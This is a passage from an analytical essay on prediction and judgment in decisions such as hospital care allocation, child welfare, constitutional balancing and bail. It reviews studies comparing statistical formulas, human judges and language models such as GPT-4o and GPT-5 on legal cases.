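Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, define judgment as working out the payoff from each action in each state of the world. Economists usually take these payoffs as given. Prediction provides information about which state holds. A bank that sees a suspicious card payment needs to know the probability of fraud, but also how much it loses by refusing an honest customer and how much by approving a thief. Likewise, a program may report that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign and a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant, but someone still has to work out what a biopsy or waiting would be worth in each case.

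Their model shows how much prediction depends on judgment. A decision maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one whose payoff may be high or low in each of two states. Suppose the states are two equally likely illnesses. The safe action is usual care, which is worth 6 in both. The risky one is an operation, which is worth either 10 or 0 to this patient. Before anyone works out which, there is a 40 per cent chance in each illness that it is worth 10. If both prediction and judgment are perfect and free, the expected payoffs are as follows:

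| What the decision maker has | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither prediction nor judgment | 6 |
| Prediction only | 6 |
| Judgment only | 6.64 |
| Both | 7.6 |

Prediction alone does not improve the decision here. Someone who knows which illness the patient has, but not what the operation would be worth to her, still expects only 4 from operating and so chooses usual care. Judgment alone helps a little, because it sometimes shows that the operation is best whichever illness she has. With both prediction and judgment, the decision maker operates exactly when it is worthwhile.

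In the full model, judgment takes time. A good prediction saves some of that time because the decision maker doesn't have to think about states that won't occur, so better prediction usually makes judgment more valuable. But if judgment is so quick that the decision maker would have thought through both states anyway, prediction and judgment become substitutes. If judgment is too slow, the decision maker does best to take the safe action without it.

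Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can judge, because they saw no way for an AI to infer a person's payoffs except through rudimentary experiments. This was reasonable in 2019 but is weaker now. A language model will readily estimate how bad a needless investigation is compared with a missed danger, and may give reasons. Its estimate could be a good forecast of what people would say if asked. Even a good forecast would not settle whether the county should act on it, because people's considered answers can be unjust to the families who bear the errors.

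Their definition is also narrower than practical judgment. It starts from a complete list of states and actions, so somebody must already have noticed the uncle's Friday visits and included them. It also assumes that payoffs are facts that can be discovered with enough thought. That assumption fits a patient working out how much she minds a side effect better than a dispute between a mother and a county.

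### Choosing what to predict

Developers have to choose the outcome that p refers to before anyone sets a threshold. Allegheny County's early use of re-referral was one poor choice. A better-documented case comes from American hospitals, which use software to select patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were sicker than white patients who received the same score from one widely used program.

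According to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on the study, the program accurately predicted future health care costs, which was its assigned task. But hospitals spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill, so low predicted spending didn't mean good health. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

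The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with separate measures of health, such as signs of uncontrolled illness. Checking the predictions against the recorded outcomes would not have exposed it, because those outcomes were also costs. A more careful threshold would not have solved it either. Even if a hospital had decided that missing a patient was 10 times as bad as helping one needlessly, the program would still have ranked patients by predicted cost.

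Spending is a sensible target for an insurer planning its budget, but a bad one when the purpose is to relieve illness. Choosing between these purposes is a value judgment. The researchers made the purpose explicit and took their finding to the manufacturer, which confirmed it in data on more than 3.5 million patients. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that a new target, which combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions, reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure.

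The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang argues, more radically, that measurable proxies cannot track values across a wide range of circumstances and that designers should mostly stop using them, according to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. The hospital case supports part of this, since spending tracked need well for some patients and badly for others. But a count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, and it served sick patients much better than spending did. People who run such a program have good reason to compare proxies even if none is perfect.

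Even a perfect measure of illness would not identify the patients who would benefit most from the program. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on the study, the program is based on the assumption that these are the patients with the greatest needs. But an extra nurse may be unable to help some very ill patients, and might keep a moderately ill one out of the hospital. A hospital that still gives those very ill patients priority may be acting fairly, but it is not choosing the patients who would benefit most.

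### Proportion as a formula

The threshold shows whether to act, but proportion also concerns how strongly. In constitutional law, proportionality is a test of whether the state may interfere with a person's rights, and it has three parts. The measure must be *suitable*, meaning that it advances a legitimate aim. It must be *necessary*, so that no milder measure would do the job equally well. Finally, in *balancing*, the gain must be important enough to justify the interference. (The law of war has a proportionality rule of its own, for harm to civilians.)

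In the invented case, taking both children into care tonight would be suitable, since it would keep them away from the uncle. It would probably fail on necessity, because an agreement that he stay away on Fridays might protect them just as well. The court would then not reach the balancing stage. Suitability and necessity depend largely on facts about what works, so most of the argument about whether proportionality is rational concerns balancing.

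Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, sets out a formula for it. Robert Alexy is a German legal philosopher, and his starting point is that the more a measure damages one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He writes the weight of the first principle against the second as a ratio:

W₁,₂ = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the first principle, and I₂ is how seriously omitting the measure would interfere with the second. Each is rated light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). W₁ and W₂ are the principles' abstract weights, which cancel out when they are equal. R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side, rated 1 if certain, 1/2 if plausible and 1/4 if merely not evidently false. A result above 1 means the measure is disproportionate. At exactly 1 there is a stalemate, and the legislature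 has discretion.

Alexy applies this to a German judgment on the criminal ban on cannabis, with personal liberty as the first principle and public health as the second, and treats their abstract weights as equal. The ban would certainly restrict liberty, so R₁ is 1. The Federal Constitutional Court regarded the legislature's assumptions about the dangers as no more than "maintainable", so R₂ is 1/2. Even if the threat to public health was serious, the bottom of the fraction is only 4 × 1/2, or 2. If the restriction of liberty had also been serious, the result would have been 4/2 = 2, and the ban would have been unconstitutional. Because the court upheld the ban, Alexy infers that it regarded the restriction as moderate at most, although it had not assigned the restriction a value.

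This is a useful way to find an unstated premise, but it depends on the spacing of the numbers. If light, moderate and serious were 1, 2 and 3, the denominator would be 1.5, a moderate restriction would give 1.33, and the court would have had to regard the ban as a light restriction. The words "light", "moderate" and "serious" don't determine whether serious is twice moderate or one and a half times moderate. Alexy accepts that lawyers cannot measure these things on a continuous scale, and he offers the numbers to illustrate the structure of the argument. He prefers doubling because he thinks a right should become disproportionately harder to override as the interference gets worse, but people who reject that view of rights will want different numbers.

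Critics object that the real judgment is made before anyone does the arithmetic. In a passage that Alexy quotes, Jürgen Habermas writes that weighing happens "either arbitrarily or unreflectively" because there are no rational standards for it. *Robert Alexy’s balancing* criticizes the uncontrollable power of judges to assign the weights. The invented case supports the objection, because the result depends on how much the supervisor trusts the school nurse, and the formula does not specify that. Taking the children away is a serious interference, and leaving them in danger would also be serious. A supervisor who finds the nurse's account plausible gets 4/2 = 2 and rejects removal, while one who considers it certain gets 4/4 = 1, a stalemate.

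Alexy largely agrees that the judgment lies in the formula's premises. He writes that its real premises "are not numbers but judgments", and adds that ordinary legal deduction also starts from judgments. A court can deduce a life sentence from a rule about murder only after deciding that killing a sleeping person counts as murder. People don't consider deduction irrational just because its premises need support.

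He also denies that judges assign the values arbitrarily, and cites a case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The constitutional court considered the award a serious interference with free speech. It rejected damages for the first insult, which it found moderate at most because the magazine had given joke titles to several people, including the federal president. It let the damages stand for the second, which it found humiliating and serious. People can dispute these ratings, but the court gave reasons for them, and a critic can say which one is wrong.

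This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't show that everyone who reasons carefully will reach the same rating, or settle who should do the rating. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* recounts Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde's separate worry that judges who balance rights take over decisions that belong to parliament. A software company that builds the ratings into a product has an even weaker claim than judges do to make those decisions.

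### Options on a par

Both the threshold and the formula assume that when two options are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good. Chang rejects this assumption. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, considers someone choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet purely for taste. Her *small-improvement argument* runs as follows:

1. The pie tastes neither better nor worse to the diner than the sorbet.
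2. Pie with whipped cream tastes better to her than pie without.
3. Pie with whipped cream still doesn't taste better to her than the sorbet.
4. If the pie and the sorbet were equally good, any improvement to the pie would make it better than the sorbet. By 2 and 3 this is not so, and they are therefore not equally good.
5. The pie is neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good.

Chang says that such options are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable and roughly in the same range of value, but good in different ways. She distinguishes parity from the lack of a common unit of measurement, since people can rank things that share no unit. For example, they can see that a lifetime's achievement contributes more to a good life than a slice of pie.

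If she is right, a system that gives every option a single score cannot represent a hard choice, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) add that parity is especially difficult for robots because it is not transitive. The plain pie is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet with the improved pie, even though the improved pie is better than the plain one.

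The obvious alternative explanation is ignorance, since one option may be better even if a person can't see which. Chang replies that the diner has authority over what tastes good to her, so she has nothing further to find out. This reply works well for desserts, but a caseworker has no such authority over whether an investigation or help with the rent would be better for the boy, and there is certainly a great deal she doesn't know. Chang argues that once parity explains some choices, it is reasonable to expect it in others, and that people can be certain enough for practical purposes. But the more a choice depends on unknown facts, the harder it is to tell parity from ignorance.

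Chang wants machines to recognize hard choices and pass them to people. She considers a coin toss permissible when options are uncertain or incomparable, but says in *Human in the Loop!* that the relation between the options never permits one in a hard choice. People can instead *commit* to an option, which on her account gives them a new reason for it. A machine might predict that commitment, but it can't make the commitment for them by predicting it. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she warns that current systems force a solution that may not be what people want. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project to build simplified systems that pass hard choices to people instead. A recruitment system would flag two candidates who are on a par, and the hiring committee would decide what mattered most. Its decision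 would also shape how the system handled later cases.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, accepts that there are hard choices but finds Chang's treatment of the technology too general. Engineers usually combine several aims in one of two ways. One is a weighted sum, which ranks every option and so hides hard choices. The other is to list every option that no alternative beats on all aims at once, but the choice between options on that list can be easy. Preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake could both be on it, since the cake is better in one respect. Wang considers language models separately because they can at least label a choice as hard. He also argues that putting a person in the loop won't be enough in many settings, such as a self-driving car that selects a path at every time step. He thinks tossing a coin is fine for small hard choices, such as whether to holiday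 in Lisbon or Barcelona.

An office could use the threshold formula to find cases to hand over to a caseworker. If its staff agree that a miss is somewhere between 4 and 10 times as bad as a needless action, a case with a probability between 0.09 and 0.20 warrants action at a ratio of 10 but not at a ratio of 4. The software could flag these cases and settle the rest. The flagged cases could reflect disagreement or uncertainty about the ratio as well as true parity. Chang distinguishes these, but a caseworker has reason to look closely at any of them. How well this works depends on how many cases are flagged, since an office that flags most of its referrals gains little from the software.

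### The exchange rate in a threshold

When an office's software applies a threshold, the office is already using a number to weigh a child's safety against a family's privacy, even if some people think no number can express that tradeoff and would rather not use one. The threshold implies that a miss is (1 − threshold) / threshold times as bad as a needless action. A threshold of 0.20, for example, implies that a miss is 4 times as bad. If the caseworker's office investigates every family with a score of 17 or more, and 30 of every 100 families with a score of 17 have a child removed, it is acting as if a missed case were about 2.3 times as bad as a needless investigation. The office may never have discussed this ratio, and staff who saw it might find it far too low.

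Weighted sums also set tradeoffs between goals. Wang describes driving software that combines safety, comfort and progress into one cost, with weights that engineers set by trying out scenarios. Nobody claims that these weights are a defensible ethical judgment, yet they determine how the car distributes risk on an ordinary road. A simulated scheme for allocating livers ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital, and the size of the penalty determines how much more urgent a distant patient's case must be to rank above a nearer one.

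Stating the rate lets people argue about it. The researchers who simulated the liver schemes ran hundreds of versions and recorded deaths, distances and differences in access between regions. They left the choice among the best versions to policymakers. Sinclair and colleagues similarly argue that putting numbers on treatment decisions helps doctors and patients use their values explicitly.

This argument is limited because only a fixed rule implies a fixed rate. A caseworker who investigates a family scored 0.15 but not one scored 0.25 may be inconsistent, or she may know something about each family that the score omits. We can't tell which from her decisions alone, and studies of bail judges face the same difficulty. Chang could also accept a published threshold without giving up parity if she regarded it as the county's commitment. Her remaining objection would be that the county made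 this commitment in advance for families in general, not for this boy and his mother.

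## Experts compared with statistical formulas, from clinical prediction to bail

To test whether experts improve on a formula when they depart from it, researchers compare the expert's and the formula's predictions with the actual outcomes in many cases. Psychologists have done this since the 1940s, and their results are the strongest evidence against trusting expert judgment.

### Formulas against clinicians

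In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions with a formula's, for outcomes including college grades, recovery from mental illness and reoffending on parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the professionals. In one study, counsellors at the University of Minnesota interviewed new students and read their files before predicting their grades. A formula that used only the students' school record and one aptitude test was at least as accurate overall.

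Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even a crude formula can predict better than experts. A linear model multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases, but Dawes found that equal weights worked nearly as well and sometimes better. At the University of Oregon, he compared an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students with professors' ratings of the same students some years later. The correlation was 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An equally weighted sum of test scores, college grades and college quality had a correlation of 0.48 with the professors' ratings.

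A formula fitted to the committee's own ratings reached 0.25, so a crude copy of the committee's judgment predicted better than the committee did. The formula applied the members' usual priorities to every file, while the members varied from one file to the next. Dawes still thought experts were needed to choose the relevant information and to say whether higher values were good or bad, but they were much worse at combining the information.

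William Grove and colleagues combined 136 comparisons of experts and statistical formulas from medicine and psychology in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the experts in only 6 to 16 per cent. The remaining studies were roughly ties. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

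A gain of 10 per cent is modest, but a formula costs very little to run, so there is reason to use one even when it only matches the experts. The evidence is harder to dismiss because it comes from so many fields.

### The broken leg

Meehl's 1954 book also contains the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would then override the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data.

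The exception is real, but a fact has to be very informative to count as one. Suppose a formula predicts that 100 defendants will come to court, and 90 of them do. An override makes the predictions more accurate only if more than half of the overridden cases are among the 10 mistakes. The expert therefore needs a clue that is more than nine times as common among the formula's mistakes as among its successes. (If one kind of error is worse than the other, the threshold formula gives a different bar.)

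An expert can have genuine insight and still make a formula's predictions less accurate by overriding it. Suppose the formula predicts that 100 defendants will all appear in court, and 10 of them fail to. The expert overrides the prediction for 2 of those 10 and for 6 of the 90 who appear. The clue she relies on is three times as common among those who fail to appear, so it is informative. But her overrides correct 2 predictions and spoil 6, which lowers accuracy from 90 to 86 per cent.

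In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. Almost every case has something unusual about it, and it is easy to build a convincing story around an unusual detail. A broken leg is a better reason than most to overrule a prediction that someone will go to the cinema, because anyone can verify it and its effect is obvious. A defendant's evasive manner is harder to verify, and it isn't obvious what it predicts. Experts also seldom keep count of how their exceptions turned out.

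### When intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein's fire commanders, whose intuitions saved lives, seem to be a counterexample. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, tried to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that intuition is reliable when the surroundings contain stable clues to what will happen and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and intensive care nurses often meet both conditions. Stock pickers and people who forecast distant political events do not, although they may feel equally confident. Kahneman and Klein therefore advised against treating confidence as evidence of skill.

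People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In one story, a doctor in the early twentieth century was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself, and each new case strengthened his belief that he could predict the disease.

Judges who decide on bail have a related problem. If a judge jails a defendant who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble, no one can find out that the decision was a mistake.

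### Outcomes that nobody sees

After an arrest in the United States, a judge can release the defendant before trial on a promise to return, attach conditions such as drug treatment, require money as security, or keep the defendant in jail. Bail decisions have attracted researchers because there are many of them and the outcomes are recorded, at least for defendants who are released.

The court data don't show what detained defendants would have done if released, a gap researchers call the *selective labels* problem. Suppose a judge releases a young man with a long criminal record because his employer has come to court to vouch for him, and he stays out of trouble. Someone who sees only the court data may conclude that young men with long records are safe to release. A formula fitted to those data would then recommend releasing other young men with long records, even those with no employer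 to vouch for them, and it would look accurate when tested on the same data. Dawes's admissions study had a similar gap, since nobody knew how the rejected applicants would have done.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges in New York City to find out what happens when defendants whom strict judges would jail are released instead. Cases reach the city's judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others, so the lenient judges' records include such defendants. The researchers started with the people the lenient judges had released and had an algorithm pick the riskiest to jail, until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would. They then compared the results with those of the stricter judges.

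Their simulations used arrests from 2008 to 2013. The results suggested that the algorithm could cut the failures it predicted, mainly missed court dates, by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 42 per cent without increasing failures.

Kleinberg and colleagues also warned that a judge might have goals the algorithm ignores, a problem they called *omitted-payoff bias*. A judge who releases a risky defendant might be worse at prediction than the algorithm, or might care that the defendant has children at home. Kleinberg and colleagues checked some of these goals and found that the algorithm could reduce violent crime and racial disparities at the same time, but they couldn't check goals that the data didn't record.

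### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

The New York simulations compared judges with an algorithm the judges had never seen. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who were shown a risk score and were free to ignore it. The study was published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same main result. It covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

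The city's tool adds up points for factors such as prior convictions and age at first arrest. It scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of committing a new crime, and recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for new crime. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

A judge may release more people than the tool recommends because she places more value on liberty, not because she predicts poorly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of her defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. To estimate outcomes for defendants who had been detained, they looked at how misconduct varied with the share of defendants below a given score that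 each judge released, and extended the trend to a judge who released them all. Without a method like this, the data were compatible with anything from 0 to 98 per cent of judges doing worse than the tool.

The researchers estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and 10 per cent did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates or new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The result hardly changed when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its cost to society. Ninety-five per cent of the judges would have done worse than a more sophisticated algorithm.

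The study also estimates that 69 per cent of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. Some of the judges' errors may also have come from misjudging who could pay bail, rather than who was risky to release. The study counts defendants who can't pay as detained, even if the judge set a small sum and expected them to go home. Angelova and colleagues report that the weaker judges required money bail more often and did particularly badly when they required it.

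### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify which ones were in the best 10 per cent, so the researchers studied what distinguished good judges by using a looser "high-skill" group of everyone who wasn't very likely to be worse than the tool. These judges overrode the tool about as often as the others and at similar levels of risk. Experience, politics and a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the group, but the researchers found no clear explanation.

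The weaker and better judges also used the tool's inputs in almost the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. To show this, the researchers fitted a formula to each group's past release decisions, much as Dawes had done with the admissions committee. The weaker judges did worse than the formula that imitated them, as the committee had. The better judges did better than theirs, which suggests that they were drawing on useful information when they departed from their usual pattern.

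Most of that information was on the report the judges read before the hearing. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither was a good sign of risk. They were more lenient towards people with documented aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, addiction and the defendant's finances.

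The better judges were also steadier. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant who had been released, usually by another judge, and then arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime. Such a case stood out, but it was no reason to jail other defendants. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rates barely moved. Across all the judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and close to zero for white ones, and misconduct didn't fall noticeably.

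So the better judges did find some "broken legs", facts that the tool missed. But they may also have improved outcomes through the conditions they set, and the comparison can't distinguish that from better prediction. At the same level of risk, they were about 9 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment helps a defendant come back to court, part of the judge's advantage over the tool would come from choosing a better response, which is closer to proportion than to forecasting.

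### The trial in Dane County

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict these results. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report on 1,891 first arrests. In each case, the judge chose between cash bail and a *signature bond*, which releases the defendant without a deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on age and nine facts about criminal history. About 25 per cent of the cases involved a new offence.

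Seeing the score made the judge agree with the recommendation more often, by 5.6 percentage points, but did not make the decisions more accurate. The judge needlessly demanded cash, or gave a signature bond to someone who went on to offend, at about the same rates as without the score.

The researchers also examined what would have happened if the score's recommendation had taken effect automatically. They could calculate only upper and lower limits, because nobody knows what the defendants on cash bail would have done without it. The score alone would still clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did, while the difference in missed offences was generally too small to be statistically significant. The language model Llama 3 showed the same pattern when the researchers gave it the score's inputs and asked it to choose. Llama 3 dates from 2024, is far behind current models,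 and had only the checklist to work from, so its failure is weak evidence of how a newer model that reads the whole file would perform.

The score's overall disadvantage depends on how bad each error is considered to be. The judge was reliably better for anyone who considers a needless demand for cash at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed offence. By the threshold formula, such a person would demand cash only when the chance of a new offence was above 64 per cent. For people who worry more about missed offences, the trial's results don't show clearly which was better, though the score did not do better at any ratio the researchers tried.

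These interim results cover about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method rather than a final conclusion.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city had the tool, so that study can't show whether judges do better with a score than without one. The Dane County trial tested this and found no improvement. Both findings could be true of the same court if the tool is good but the judges use it poorly.

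The two studies disagree on whether the machine alone beats the judge, and much of the disagreement comes from how they make the comparison. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so they test only how well the tool ranks people by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the recommendation as the county issues it, including the threshold for recommending cash bail. A score can rank people better than the judge does and still lead to worse decisions because its threshold is too harsh.

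Some invented figures show how. Out of 100 defendants, 25 would offend if released without bail.

| Who decides | People given cash bail | Needless bail | Missed offences | Total errors | Cost if a miss counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 20 | 12 | 17 | 29 | 46 |
| The score, at the official threshold | 40 | 25 | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| The score, at the judge's rate | 20 | 11 | 16 | 27 | 43 |

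A study like the one in the mid-Atlantic city would compare the first row with the third and find that the score is better, while one like Dane County's would compare the first two rows and find that the judge makes fewer errors. If a missed offence is twice as bad as needless bail, the score does slightly better than the judge even at its official threshold.

This probably explains part of the real disagreement, because the recommendations in Dane County were harsher than the judge's decisions whenever the two differed much. Other differences are harder to assess. The studies used different tools, and one measured detention while the other measured demands for cash bail, which some defendants could pay. The city's judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything the report left out. Dane County's judges may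 also resemble the city's better judges.

The randomized trial in Dane County reliably estimates the effect of showing the score, but it puts only wide limits on how the score would perform alone. The larger study estimates the tool's performance alone precisely, provided its estimates of the missing outcomes are right. An office considering buying a score should give more weight to the trial, since it tests what the office would actually do. The larger study is more useful to a court that already has a tool and is deciding how freely its judges should override it. Most of those judges should override it less freely than they do now, but a strict rule would also bind the few who improve on the tool.

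### Recommendations as cover

Both studies treat an override as a difference of opinion about risk or about thresholds. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, finds that judges also respond to a recommendation when it adds no new information about risk. From March 2011, pretrial officers in Kentucky used a fixed checklist to rate defendants as low, moderate or high risk, and could mention the rating when they telephoned the judge. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same, and judges could still require money bail by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

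Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, where a score of 13 led to a lenient recommendation and a score of 14 did not. Before the law, defendants just below the line were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because judges heard a milder label. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The law also required judges to consider the rating, which they seem to have done in only about 80 per cent of cases before. After allowing for this, Albright finds that the recommendation itself accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent over the 16 per cent of defendants just above the line who avoided money bail.

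The effect also appeared among defendants who were obviously low risk, those facing minor charges with no risk factors. Before the law, 66 per cent of them avoided money bail. Afterwards, the share rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shields judges from blame. A judge who releases someone without bail is criticized if that person commits a crime, but if the state recommended the release, the judge can point to the state. Albright cites New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. The Kentucky data fit this explanation but don't measure blame directly. Judges may instead have read the law as an instruction to value liberty more highly, or disliked having to give a reason. On any of these accounts, adding a "recommended action" to the screen can affect decisions in ways the forecast alone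 would not.

The recommendation also involved a policy choice, because the checklist's predictions could not determine where the lenient recommendation should stop. About 90 per cent of defendants fell into the low or moderate groups, but before the law only 32 per cent of all defendants avoided money bail. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14.

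### Proportion and tradeoffs behind the error rate

Both bail studies code each decision as one of two values. The Dane County study therefore counts a demand for $200 the same as a demand for $20,000. If the defendant would not have offended, it counts both as the same error, though anyone who cares about proportion would call the $20,000 demand much worse.

The trial's measure also depends only on what the defendant would do on a signature bond. If he would commit an offence with or without cash bail, demanding cash counts as correct even though it would not prevent the offence. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain that removing it would take stronger assumptions.

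An error rate can also hide a tradeoff. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released went on to miss court or be arrested again. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been only 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everyone. But because more defendants would have been free, the number who missed court or were arrested again would have risen from about 13 to nearly 15 in every 100 defendants.

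The researchers estimated the dollar value of both kinds of change. Replacing the judges with the tool while keeping their release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, worth $2.8 million. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year and recover $58 million in earnings and benefits. At the study's prices, the additional offences would cost roughly $2 million, far less than the amount recovered. However, those prices are deliberately low, and the victims would receive none of the defendants' earnings. In these estimates, the number of people released matters far more than the accuracy of the ranking.

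Bail also suits this kind of comparison unusually well, because the city's law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The caseworker with the score of 17 has no such restriction. Suppose she overrides a recommendation to investigate and arranges help with the rent instead. A study of this design would count her decision as a mistake if a court later removed the boy, and as a success if he stayed at home, even if he was cold and hungry.

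## Language models tested as judges

When a bail judge releases a defendant, the court eventually finds out whether he comes back, but nothing that happens after an appeal judge upholds a conviction shows whether she was right. Most researchers who give legal cases to language models therefore compare the models' decisions with those of human judges, or with the answer the researchers consider legally correct, and a model can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

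### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated appeal based on a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier tested 31 US federal judges on the same appeal, and law students had also been tested on it. The model received the facts, the legal arguments and summaries of earlier decisions, and had to affirm or reverse the lower court's ruling. The researchers varied whether the defendant was portrayed as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the ruling agreed or conflicted with precedent.

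Precedent, but not sympathy, strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while the students decided much as the model did. The size of the difference is uncertain because the 31 judges were split among four versions of the case, with only about eight per version.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. Their paper, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, reports that the model's responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

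The training text may explain this. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner argued that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions. Judges rarely write that they felt sorry for a defendant, so the opinions contain little evidence that pity affected a ruling.

### Which state's law applies

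Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, on a more technical problem that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 federal judges. Suppose two people who live in Nebraska have a car accident in Kansas, and one sues the other. The court must decide which state's law governs. A Wyoming court must apply the law of the place where the accident happened, Kansas. South Dakota has a looser standard that favors the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the researchers took to be Nebraska because both people live there.

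The experiment had eight versions, which differed in the court, the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic. GPT-5 always gave the answer that the researchers considered correct, while the judges did so in 52 per cent of cases. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92, o4-mini 79 and Llama 4 Maverick 75, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 50. Strict legal correctness therefore varies from one language model to another.

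A judge could score near 50 per cent by guessing, or by always applying the law of the place of the accident, which would be right in every Wyoming version and wrong in every South Dakota version. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains a related flaw in the design, which Klerman and Spamann acknowledged. Wyoming differs from South Dakota both in having a strict rule and in which state's law it favours, so the results can't separate respect for rules from a preference for the law of the place of the accident.

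This time, sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges or on GPT-5. The judges' response to sympathy in the war crimes appeal may therefore depend on the kind of case, or may be partly due to the small sample.

### Bias or equity

Posner and Saran regard the judges' departures from the rules as a strength, because a judge can set a rule aside when following it would give a bad result. Aristotle called this correction of the law *equity*. For example, an ambulance driver who enters a park closed to vehicles has broken the rule as written, but few people would want a judge to fine him.

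The US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes another argument, which compares GPT-4o with law students. GPT-4o decided almost as the students did, and Posner asked in his lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Anyone who thinks professional judges decide better than students should conclude that they also decide better than GPT-4o.

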